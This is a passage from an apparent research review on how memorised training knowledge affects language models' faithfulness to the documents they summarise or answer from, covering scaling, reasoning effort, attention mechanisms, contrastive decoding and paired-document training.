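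It makes sense that recalling a good reference summary would improve fidelity, since that summary describes the same article. But as the number of copies increased to 20, ROUGE continued to rise, while the evaluator's consistency scores rose and then fell.

Some of the improvement may also have come from practice with this kind of summary. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) gave GPT-2 Large extra training on either the test articles and their summaries or other articles and summaries from the same collection. Both helped about equally. Training on the test summaries without the articles left the model worse than no extra training. Jiang and colleagues made no comparison of this kind, so their results can't separate memorisation from practice. The WMT 2024 test did so for translation and showed that most of the gain was specific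 to the sentences the model had seen.

### Errors repeated from training summaries

Overlap can also affect fidelity when the test article and its summary are new but the summary resembles ones from training. Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, studied this in BART, PEGASUS and other models trained to summarise on pairs of articles and summaries. For each test article, they computed the share of four-word sequences in the reference summary that also occurred in the training summaries, then grouped the articles by this share.

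The models scored much higher when the expected summary resembled the training summaries. On BBC articles, their ROUGE-2 scores, which measure shared word pairs, were up to five times as high in the most similar group as in the least similar. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, they were up to 1.5 times as high.

Higher scores did not mean better fidelity. As similarity increased on BBC articles, a smaller share of the names, dates and numbers in the models' summaries came from the article, and a larger share appeared only in the reference summary. The reference summaries often contained details that the articles lacked, as Maynez and colleagues had also found. Guessing such details correctly raises a model's ROUGE score, even though they are extrinsic errors.

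Repeated training summaries also caused intrinsic errors. One CNN article was about the congressional committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. BART, PEGASUS and a third model, BRIO, all wrote instead about an investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, a subject that the training summaries mentioned several times.

To test this more systematically, Choubey and colleagues chose 50 names, dates and other details that were common in the training summaries, and edited test articles to give different ones. In one article, they changed a painting's completion date from 1602 to 1802, but a model still called it a 17th-century painting. They repeated the test with BART models trained on fewer, less repetitive summaries.

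| Training summaries | New detail correct | Detail left out | Detail wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 204,000 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 36.0% |
| 136,000, with no four-word sequence more than 25 times | 45.0% | 26.3% | 28.7% |
| 44,000, with no four-word sequence more than twice | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |

The model trained on all the summaries made the most mistakes, despite having the most examples. The model trained on the least repetitive data made the fewest, partly because it more often left the detail out. Each row covers 300 summaries but only 100 different edits, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

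A human comparison on 100 recent CNN articles gave a less decisive result in the same direction. Annotators found fewer invented facts in the summary by the less repetitively trained BBC-style model for 17 articles, and in the other model's summary for 13. These were small models trained to imitate one outlet's summaries. Current chat models learn from much more varied material, so the error rates don't apply to them.

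### Classic books, with and without the text

A famous novel overlaps with the training data far more than a news article does. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model the full text of such a book still improves its summary. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *Don Quixote*. Each model wrote five summaries from the title and author alone, and five from the full text with an instruction not to use prior knowledge.

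The same two models then acted as judges. They compared every summary from memory, Iᵢ, with every summary from the text, Eⱼ, so that each book's score was

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(Iᵢ, Eⱼ), with i and j running from 1 to 5.

Here c is 1 if the judge prefers the summary from memory, −1 if it prefers the one from the text, and 0 for a tie. If the summaries from the text won 20 of the 25 comparisons, lost 3 and tied 2, the score would be 3 − 20 = −17.

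Full text won overall. The average score was negative for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20. But memory did better on a few books:

- *Ulysses* had positive scores in most combinations.
- *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some of them.
- *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between −25 and −3 when GPT-4.1 did.

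These exceptions may be due more to poor reading than to good memory. Fu and colleagues found that some of the summaries Gemini wrote from the text of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, possibly because it tried to cover the many cantos one by one. *The Count of Monte Cristo* has nearly half a million words, and models often miss information in the middle of very long inputs.

The scores are weak evidence of fidelity because the judges had to decide which summary was more complete and were not told to check either one against the book. A summary of *The Count of Monte Cristo* with an invented duel might even win because it contained an extra event. The prompt also always put the summary from memory first, so any preference the judges had for the first or second position would have affected the scores.

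The summaries written from the text weren't free of stored knowledge either. The researchers left out the title and author, but a model can easily recognise *Hamlet* from its text. The comparison by Hicke and colleagues described earlier is closer to a test of fidelity. In that comparison, more sentences matched no chapter when the models wrote without the text.

A model working from memory can also mix up different versions of a story. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a summary of Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote without access to the text. The prompt asked for the original book, not an adaptation, but the model drew on the television series. A reader who knew neither the book nor the series would have had no reason to doubt the summary.

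### Books that models have probably not seen

A model summarizing a new book is less likely to be recalling the plot from its training data. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 14 people who had recently read novels published in 2023 or 2024 checked summaries of 26 of them. Five models wrote the summaries, and GPT-4 split them into 3,158 claims. The readers had access to the full text and gave quotations and reasons for their verdicts where they could. The checking took about 11 hours per book.

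| Model | Faithful claims | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 65.4% |

The readers couldn't verify the remaining claims. These models are long out of date, but even in 2024 a model could summarise a largely unfamiliar novel with about nine in ten claims fully supported. Most of the unfaithful claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship. About half required indirect reasoning to refute, such as working out from several scenes that a character was not under pressure from his father.

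Some errors involved information from outside the story. One summary called the novel *Wildfire* the first in its series, but it is the second, and the book doesn't mention its place in the series. Most of the models also confused characters with people named in the acknowledgements or the author's biography, which the researchers had left in the text. A detail that seems to come from outside the document can therefore come from the document itself.

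The models had probably learned little about these books in training. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the claims without the text, its F1 score was only 0.31 for faithful claims and 0.17 for unfaithful ones. But some of the novels came out in 2023, so the newest models could have been trained on reviews or extracts. Access to the text did not make language models reliable judges, since even with the entire book, Claude 3 Opus reached an F1 score of only 0.58 in identifying unfaithful claims.

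Kim and colleagues did not include classics, so their results can't show whether training on a book makes a model's summaries of it more or less faithful. Their figures aren't comparable with those of Fu and colleagues, who used other models and measured completeness. A fair comparison would need books that differ only in whether they were in the training data.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses such pairs to measure how much of a book Llama 3.1 can reproduce word for word. One pair is Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games*, which was in the model's training data, and *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series that came out after its training cutoff. The setting of both books would be familiar to the model, but its training data included the text of only one. If readers checked summaries of both, the difference in fidelity would nearly isolate the effect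 of training-data overlap from that of topical familiarity.

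## Do larger models and longer reasoning reduce the dependence on memory?

Larger models and longer reasoning do not consistently reduce the dependence on memory. They usually improve accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. But models still do better on familiar documents, and in some tests larger models or longer reasoning led to more answers that the document did not support.

Increasing a model's size could plausibly either increase or reduce its dependence on memory. A larger model can store more facts, so it has more to add to a document and more that the document can contradict. It is also usually better at following an instruction to use only the document and at combining details from different paragraphs, so it should need outside knowledge less. Longer reasoning could also have either effect, because a model that writes out its steps can check each one against the text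 but can also bring in a remembered fact at any step.

### Accuracy and the familiarity gap

Tighidet and colleagues, who compared Wikipedia passages with fictitious copies, rank models by their accuracy on the copies. They also report two measures of how much the replacements hurt:

gap = accuracy on originals − accuracy on copies

error ratio = (100% − accuracy on copies) ÷ (100% − accuracy on originals).

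Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of questions correctly on the originals and 92.30% on the copies, a gap of 3.37 points. Its error rates were therefore 4.33% and 7.70%, a ratio of about 1.78. Over 1,200 questions, that is 52 errors on the originals and about 92 on the copies.

| Model | Wrong on originals | Wrong on copies | Gap, points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.3% | 7.7% | 3.37 | 1.78 |
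| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.3% | 9.7% | 3.38 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8.3% | 11.2% | 2.95 | 1.36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9.3% | 12.4% | 3.10 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 10.9% | 13.7% | 2.74 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.8% | 14.1% | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 23.1% | 1.37 | 1.06 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 19.1% | 24.4% | 5.31 | 1.28 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 30.8% | 33.6% | 2.83 | 1.09 |

A model can have a small gap and still read poorly. One that guessed at random would have no gap. Llama's gap is less than half of Claude's, but Llama got three times as many questions wrong on the copies, so Claude is still the better choice for reading an unfamiliar contract.

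The error ratio can mislead in the opposite way, because a few more errors can double a very small total. A model that got 1% of the originals and 2% of the copies wrong would have a worse ratio than any model in the table, although it would miss only one more question in a hundred.

The replacements generally affected the more accurate models more when measured by the error ratio, but the gap in points shows no clear trend. On the reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models lost similar amounts, so there is no sign that the stronger models had overcome the problem.

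### Early evidence on size

In the first experiments on knowledge conflicts, larger models relied more on memory. Longpre and colleagues ran their substituted-answer test on T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

Training-data overlap probably caused much of this, since larger models memorise more of their training examples. In Kocyigit and colleagues' translation experiment, contamination likewise had 2.5 times as large an effect at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion. But the largest T5 models gave the original answer more often even when it had not appeared in the question-answering training.

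Monteiro and colleagues found in 2024 that model size helped with recall more reliably than with reading. On TriviaQA questions, larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, even without a document. Results were mixed on questions about invented documents. GPT-3.5 beat the newer GPT-4o, Claude Haiku beat Claude Sonnet, and Command R beat Command R+.

This is weak evidence about size. The companies had not published the size of most of these models, so the researchers partly inferred it from names and prices. Their recall score also favours models that write long replies.

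The best-known evidence that size can do harm comes from a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, described by McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) in *Inverse Scaling*. "Larger" here means trained with more computing power, through either more parameters or more data. Three of the eleven winning tasks set an instruction against something the model had learned:

- Memo Trap asks for a variation on a well-known phrase. For example, the model has to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".
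- Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors".
- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. If π is redefined as 462, its first digit is 4.

People found the tasks easy, and crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every example they checked. On Memo Trap, most model series got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Training models to follow instructions didn't reliably help. On Resisting Correction, two instruction-trained series showed an even stronger decline.

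McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. If so, this tendency would also produce intrinsic errors when a model copies or summarises a document with unusual wording.

Such trends don't necessarily continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance recovered in sufficiently large models on six of the eleven tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, performance either recovered or stayed flat on all eleven. These results are several years old and can't show whether a current model would make the "fonder" mistake, although the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the contest's tasks to illustrate the problem.

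### Recent comparisons within one family

Comparing models from different developers reveals little about the effect of size, because their training differs too. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), which uses documents about a simulated world, Llama 3.1 405B scored 52.7%, below much smaller Qwen models. Comparisons within a model family are better but still imperfect. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models in a family do better on both knowledge and reasoning, by uneven amounts, but notes that training data and other design choices vary along with size.

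*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison, covering 39 open models and 3,344 questions. Each question comes with two versions of the same text. One contains the answer. In the other, the researchers removed, blurred or replaced the key information, so the correct reply is "I don't know". They instructed the models to use only the text. An answer given without evidence in the text counts as an extrinsic error, whether it comes from memory or is a guess.

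The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which has a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. "Both right" means the model answered correctly when the evidence was there and declined to answer when it wasn't.

| Qwen3 size | Answered without evidence, thinking off | Both right, thinking off | Answered without evidence, thinking on | Both right, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
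| 0.6B | 48.3% | 27.3% | 84.3% | 11.1% |
| 1.7B | 48.2% | 26.3% | 84.7% | 10.7% |
| 4B | 27.3% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
| 8B | 18.4% | 50.6% | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| 14B | 26.2% | 55.5% | 49.1% | 40.0% |
| 32B | 33.8% | 51.7% | 56.4% | 35.1% |

With thinking off, the 32B model answered without evidence almost twice as often as the 8B model. But it also found more of the answers that were in the text (78% against 64%), partly because the 8B model declined to answer 27% of the answerable questions. The larger model was more likely to answer whether or not the text contained the evidence, and the two models' combined scores were almost equal.

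By contrast, Llama 3.1 70B answered without evidence less often than the 8B version (29% against 49%), and the rate also fell slightly among the larger Qwen3.5 models.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often models gave the correct answer without evidence, which they call internal knowledge leakage. Leakage increased with size in most model families, and they conclude that larger models are more likely to rely on internal knowledge. However, leakage counts only correct answers, so it would also rise if larger models used memory no more often but recalled answers more accurately. Suppose a smaller and a larger model each answer 30% of the questions that lack evidence. If the smaller model gets 20% of those answers right and the larger gets 50%, their leakage is 6% and 15%, even though they are equally unfaithful because they answer without evidence equally often.

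*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only facts that each model already knows. The study put a false claim before a question, as in "Remember that London is the capital of France", and measured how often the model accepted it. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models accepted fewer claims, so they kept more often to the facts they knew. The Qwen3 chat models accepted most of the claims at every size from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Rejecting a claim isn't necessarily a failure of fidelity here, because the claims were remarks by a user and the prompt didn't ask the model to treat them as true.

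Larger models also lost more details in an experiment on compressing text. *When Less is More* (2026) used the same procedure to train models of different sizes to turn a text into a much shorter sequence of numbers, from which a separate model reconstructed it. Some texts contained altered facts, such as a false birthplace for Einstein, to test whether the alterations survived. At 16-fold compression, accuracy fell from 83% with the 4B Qwen3 model to 67% with the 32B one, and from 82% with the 3B Llama model to 65% with the 90B one. A standard measure of word overlap with the source hardly fell for Qwen and rose for Llama, so it would not have revealed this loss.

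The researchers attribute these errors to larger models overwriting the text with what they already know. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell at least as much on questions that did not depend on altered facts but on relationships within the text, such as who did what to whom. Compression is also a specialised task, so the result may not apply to ordinary summaries.

Larger models are more faithful on some tasks. *RSAT* (2026) studies small models that answer questions about tables and attribute their answers to the tables. Faithfulness rose from 0.847 to 0.977 between the smallest and largest Qwen models tested, and from 0.480 to 0.972 between the smallest and largest Llama models. The largest models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these gains don't conflict with declines among much larger models.

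### Does longer reasoning help?

In the Qwen3 results above, thinking made models of every size more likely to answer without evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve Qwen models, including some newer than Qwen3, with thinking on and off, and thinking raised the rate in ten. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5 9B, where the rate fell from 32% to 17%. All the models had instructions to reason step by step even with thinking off, so the results compare less reasoning with more.

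The researchers suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct answers and treats "I don't know" as wrong. That would explain why a model keeps looking for an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer comes from memory. Longer reasoning may also lead a model to draw an unsupported inference from the text.

Tighidet and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo 3 7B, Think and Instruct, on reasoning questions and fictitious copies of them. Only Think was trained to write out its reasoning. It scored 15.00 points higher than Instruct on the originals but only 12.62 points higher on the copies, so its familiarity gap, the difference in accuracy between originals and copies, was 2.38 points larger.

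Think's larger overall gap comes entirely from questions that the passage didn't answer. Think was more likely to give an unsupported answer to these questions when the country was invented than when it was real, while Instruct was less likely to. When the answer changed, the two models lost almost the same amount, and when it stayed the same, Think lost less. The larger gap therefore doesn't seem to show that reasoning makes a model more dependent on familiar facts, since Think could hardly have remembered anything about an invented country.

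Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is a cleaner test, because nothing about its training changes. GPT-OSS 20B has three effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, copies | Gap, points | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 | 1.44 to 4.77 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 | 2.89 to 5.86 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 | 2.80 to 5.98 |

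Medium reasoning effort improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar passages, but part of the gain disappeared at high effort. The gap between the two kinds of passage was significant at every setting, so more reasoning did not remove the advantage of familiar passages. The gap appeared to increase, but the differences between settings were not significant, so the increase may be due to chance.

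The choice of reasoning effort also complicates comparisons between model sizes. The leaderboard score for GPT-OSS 20B matches its low-effort result. At medium effort, its error ratio would rise from 1.34 to 10.10 ÷ 5.75 ≈ 1.76, almost the same as Claude's. The gap changes more between low and medium effort than between the 20B and 120B models.

Reasoning helps in at least one related task. Lee and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Qwen-3 were better than the ordinary versions at grading answers against a false reference.

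### What about the strongest current models?

These trends are weak evidence about how the strongest current models behave. The most capable model that Tighidet and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Zhang and colleagues compared only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the models that Du and colleagues tested had at most 30 billion. Companies rarely publish the size of their commercial models, so outsiders usually can't plot fidelity against size for them.

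The few results on newer commercial models are mixed. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4o at grading against a false reference, but GPT-5.2 was much less accurate when it had to answer from implausible passages. Both results could be due more to later training than to size.

The existing tests may also become too easy to settle the question. If a future model answers 99% of the questions about the fictitious copies correctly, its score on the real versions can be at most one point higher, however much it relies on memory in harder documents. Researchers would then need to test models at several levels of reasoning effort, using longer passages or harder questions in matched real and fictitious versions.

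## How does stored knowledge get into the output, and what keeps it out?

Stored knowledge seems to enter an answer in two steps. Feed-forward layers add facts learned in training to the model's representation of a familiar name in the prompt, and attention then carries those facts to the position where the model produces the next word. Attention can also copy the document's answer to that position, or weaken the recalled facts before they reach it. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which a document contradicts one well-known fact, so it explains intrinsic errors better than extrinsic ones.

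### One word's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to every vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

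Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has several attention heads. At a given position, a head gives a weight wⱼ to that position and every earlier one, and outputs

Σⱼ wⱼ V xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and V is a matrix of learned numbers. If the weight on "Rome" is large, the head mostly passes on information from "Rome".

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, with no direct access to the others. It computes W₂ f(W₁ x), where x is the vector at that position, f is a simple function, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The matrices are the same for every prompt, so the layer can add information about Paris to the vector for "France" even if the document names Rome as the capital. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

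Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, tested this account by disabling parts of GPT-2 XL, an old 48-layer model. They used only capitals the model knew. Disabling the early feed-forward layers strongly affected the answer's probability, while disabling the late ones had little or no effect. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, where it brought information to the final position.

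The researchers then blocked attention from the final position to particular words. When the model answered "Paris", blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, but blocking "France" in the document's sentence made it less probable, so the document's mention of France had helped to bring in the stored fact that contradicted the document.

When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time. But it now copied "Paris" from the prompt instead of extracting it from "France". Stored knowledge can thus influence which part of a document a model copies.

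### Heads that favour memory or the document

Jin and colleagues found that some of the later heads among GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads mainly promote the remembered answer (memory heads) and others mainly promote the document's answer (context heads). To test whether these heads affect the model's answers, the researchers set the output of selected heads to zero. Across eight models, switching off heads that worked against the document's answer raised the share of answers taken from the document from 50.3% to 88.8%. Switching off heads that worked against the remembered answer raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%.

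The table shows how often three of the models gave the document's answer when the false capital appeared in a longer passage instead of a single sentence.

| Model | Unchanged | Told to use the document | Heads switched off | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 52.8% | 75.2% | 91.3% | 94.4% |
| GPT-J | 56.9% | 76.4% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0% | 2.2% | 73.4% | 85.3% |

The researchers had chosen the heads using only single sentences about capitals, so the method carried over to a new format. It also worked, though less consistently, on questions about languages, countries and continents. But a plain instruction sometimes worked better than switching off heads. On the single-sentence version, GPT-2 XL followed the document 87.5% of the time with an instruction and 68.9% with the heads off.

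In later work, the division between the two kinds of head is less clear. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found heads that contribute to both answers at once, and describes how ordinary training tends to produce them. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, the same work found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. The term "memory head" therefore better describes what a head does in a particular kind of prompt than a permanent role.

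Attention can also weaken recall earlier, before the remembered answer reaches the final position. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, 2026) studied models that accept text and images. They gave the models a false written statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then identified the subject either by name or with a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave the remembered answer 2.2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83.0% of the time if it showed a picture.

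To find out why, the researchers measured

M = log P(remembered answer) − log P(document's answer).

They first blocked the flow of information from the false statement to the subject's name. M rose sharply, meaning the models now favoured memory. When they repeated the test with the feed-forward outputs at the name restored to their values from a normal run, most of the rise disappeared. The false statement had evidently worked by reducing what the feed-forward layers added about the subject.

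With pictures, the same two changes had little effect. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that the models take too many layers to identify who or what a picture shows, so the document can't suppress recall in time. The difference varied greatly between models and questions. It was small throughout for Gemma 3 27B, and close to zero in most models for birth years.

### Signals that a name is familiar

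Recall also depends on whether the model recognises the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

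They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's vectors down into a few active components from a large set. For each component they computed

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

Some components responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four types of subject. For example, one responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The most general of these components were in the middle layers.

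The researchers then changed the signals directly by adding a multiple of a component's direction d to the model's vectors:

x → x + αd.

Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question, including, in one example, a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The "known" signal also increased later heads' attention to the name, and the "unknown" signal reduced it. These heads were among those that extract facts about a subject, which suggests how recognition could control recall.

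These results show that the signals can affect answers, but not how much they do in ordinary use. The added vectors were about twice as long as the ones they changed, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

Claude seems to have a similar mechanism. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes Anthropic research in which Claude declined by default to answer unfamiliar questions, but "known entity" circuits could override the refusal, sometimes wrongly. A familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has stored the particular fact, so this override could explain why models invent details about subjects they have only partly learned.

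A famous name in a report might activate the same signal and lead the model to add details from memory, which would be extrinsic errors. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this, because they gave the models no documents.

### What the experiments leave open

Most of these studies use a short prompt with one disputed fact and two known answers. In a long summary, the model has to choose what to include, combine distant passages and keep track of many names. It may also add something the document doesn't mention, and then a context head has no competing answer to copy. None of the experiments above traced such an addition through the model.

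Researchers also often infer a mechanism from behaviour alone. For example, Jeripity Venkata cited memory and context heads as a basis for the competition between a document and a remembered answer, but measured only the models' replies.

Models lost accuracy when Tighidet and colleagues replaced the details in Wikipedia passages, and the researchers describe the mechanism as an open question. One possibility is that a common association outweighs a detail in the prompt. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this by describing a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then adding a fact that ruled one of them out. In their example, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because texts often mention him together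 with relativity.

Across 2,925 such questions, error rates for eight configurations of recent models ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so missing knowledge wasn't the only cause. The researchers also derive a formula in which the more frequent association determines the answer, but it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Such shortcuts also can't easily explain the results of Tighidet and colleagues, whose models rarely gave the real answer when they were wrong about a fictitious passage.

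### Context-aware decoding

Remedies offer another way to test the explanation. If stored knowledge makes its own contribution to the next word, subtracting that contribution should make the output follow the document more closely. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced a method that does this, called context-aware decoding. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word y twice, once with the document and once without it, and combines the results:

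adjusted P(y) ∝ P(y | document) × [P(y | document) ÷ P(y | no document)]^α.

The adjustment raises a word's probability if the document makes the word more likely, and lowers it if the model would have predicted the word without the document. α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) used 0.9, the suggested value for knowledge conflicts, and notes that running the model twice doubles the computation.

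Take the travel brochure that wrongly dates the Eiffel Tower's opening to 1899. Suppose a model has written "The tower opened in" and has only three candidates for the next word. With α = 1, each word's score is its probability with the brochure, squared, divided by its probability without it. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Next word | With the brochure | Without it | Score | Adjusted probability |
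|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 1899 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 1989 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Ordinary decoding would most likely produce the true date, 1889, from memory. The adjustment makes 1899 clearly the most probable, as fidelity requires. It also nearly doubles the probability of 1989, which is neither in the brochure nor the true date. This happens because the formula boosts any word that the document makes more probable, even if the document doesn't support it.

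In tests with false capitals, the method works as the explanation predicts. On the longer passages that Jin and colleagues used, it raised the share of answers that followed the document from 4.0% to 70.6% for Llama 2 7B, and from 52.8% to 63.6% for GPT-2 XL.

But always subtracting stored knowledge can make writing worse. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) had Llama 2 7B reply in conversations using supplied facts. The scores below come from automatic measures on FaithDial, one of their datasets.

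| Decoding method | Faithfulness | Coherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the most probable word | 86.9 | 57.3 | 31.4 |
| Context-aware decoding | 90.4 | 52.8 | 29.2 |
| Collaborative decoding | 90.8 | 57.6 | 35.6 |

Collaborative decoding, the researchers' own method, adds the model's prediction without the supplied facts to its prediction with them, rather than subtracting it. The prediction without the facts gets less weight when the two differ or when the model is unsure without the facts. The method also favours words that closely match the supplied text. Its scores suggest that a model can use what it learned in training for fluent phrasing without becoming less faithful, although favouring matching words may account for much of the faithfulness.

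Researchers are still refining the idea. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) presents another contrastive method and cites a variant called "no-worse context-aware decoding", whose name refers to the problem of making good outputs worse.

### Training on paired documents

Another approach is to train the model to notice when a document doesn't contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark pairs each question with one text that answers it and one that doesn't, also used such pairs for training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable:

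- When the text was insufficient, the model gained a point for replying "I don't know" and lost one for answering.
- When the text was sufficient, it gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for declining and got nothing for a wrong answer.

They compared this with training in which the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different datasets. Questions in one dataset required several passages, while those in the other were about a single passage. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

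| Training | Several passages: answered without evidence | Several passages: declined despite evidence | One passage: answered without evidence | One passage: declined despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Several-passage questions answerable, one-passage unanswerable | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| The reverse | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

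With mismatched data, the model apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the text. Paired training reduced answers without evidence by about two thirds. This training wasn't designed to remove facts from the model, so how often a model adds unsupported information must depend on its habits as well as the amount of knowledge it has stored.

Paired training also helped with documents that contradict real-world facts, although none of the training data came from that part of the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about these documents rose from 29.6% to 47.0%. Qwen3 4B improved much less, from 36.9% to 40.7%.

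The mixture of examples also matters, and an even split between answerable and unanswerable questions worked best. When all the examples were answerable, both Llama models tested answered every question that lacked evidence. With only unanswerable examples, no model could both answer when it should and decline when it should.

The main drawback of paired training is that a model may decline too often. Qwen3 1.7B declined 10.8% of answerable one-passage questions before the training and 23.6% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training does not affect general abilities, and most scores changed little, but Qwen3 4B fell from 34.9% to 31.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The same editing procedure also produced both the training and test texts, so the models may have improved partly by learning to recognise edited passages.

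### Training without names

*Knowledgeless Language Models* tries to prevent the model from learning most facts in the first place. Before training, a program replaces the names of people, places, organisations and works with labels such as PERSON74. The program leaves dates and numbers unchanged and misses 10% to 13% of the names. The researchers trained matched pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text. When someone uses the anonymised-text model, the program replaces the names in the question and document, then restores them in the answer.

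Anonymised-text models have almost no stored knowledge but do better when given a document. In a test where models could search Wikipedia, 13.2% of the anonymised-text model's answers to NQ questions were unsupported, compared with 21.5% of the ordinary model's. It also searched more often, so it may have had more evidence.

The researchers also varied the share of detected names that they replaced. The table shows average scores for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

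| Training text | Factual tasks with a document | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half of names replaced | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters replaced | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All replaced | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| Random words masked | 44.0 | 28.7 |
| Original first, then names replaced | 46.8 | 28.5 |

The steady trend in the first four rows supports the view that stored facts about names interfere with reading. Random masking had only a small effect, so damaging the text does not by itself explain the benefit.

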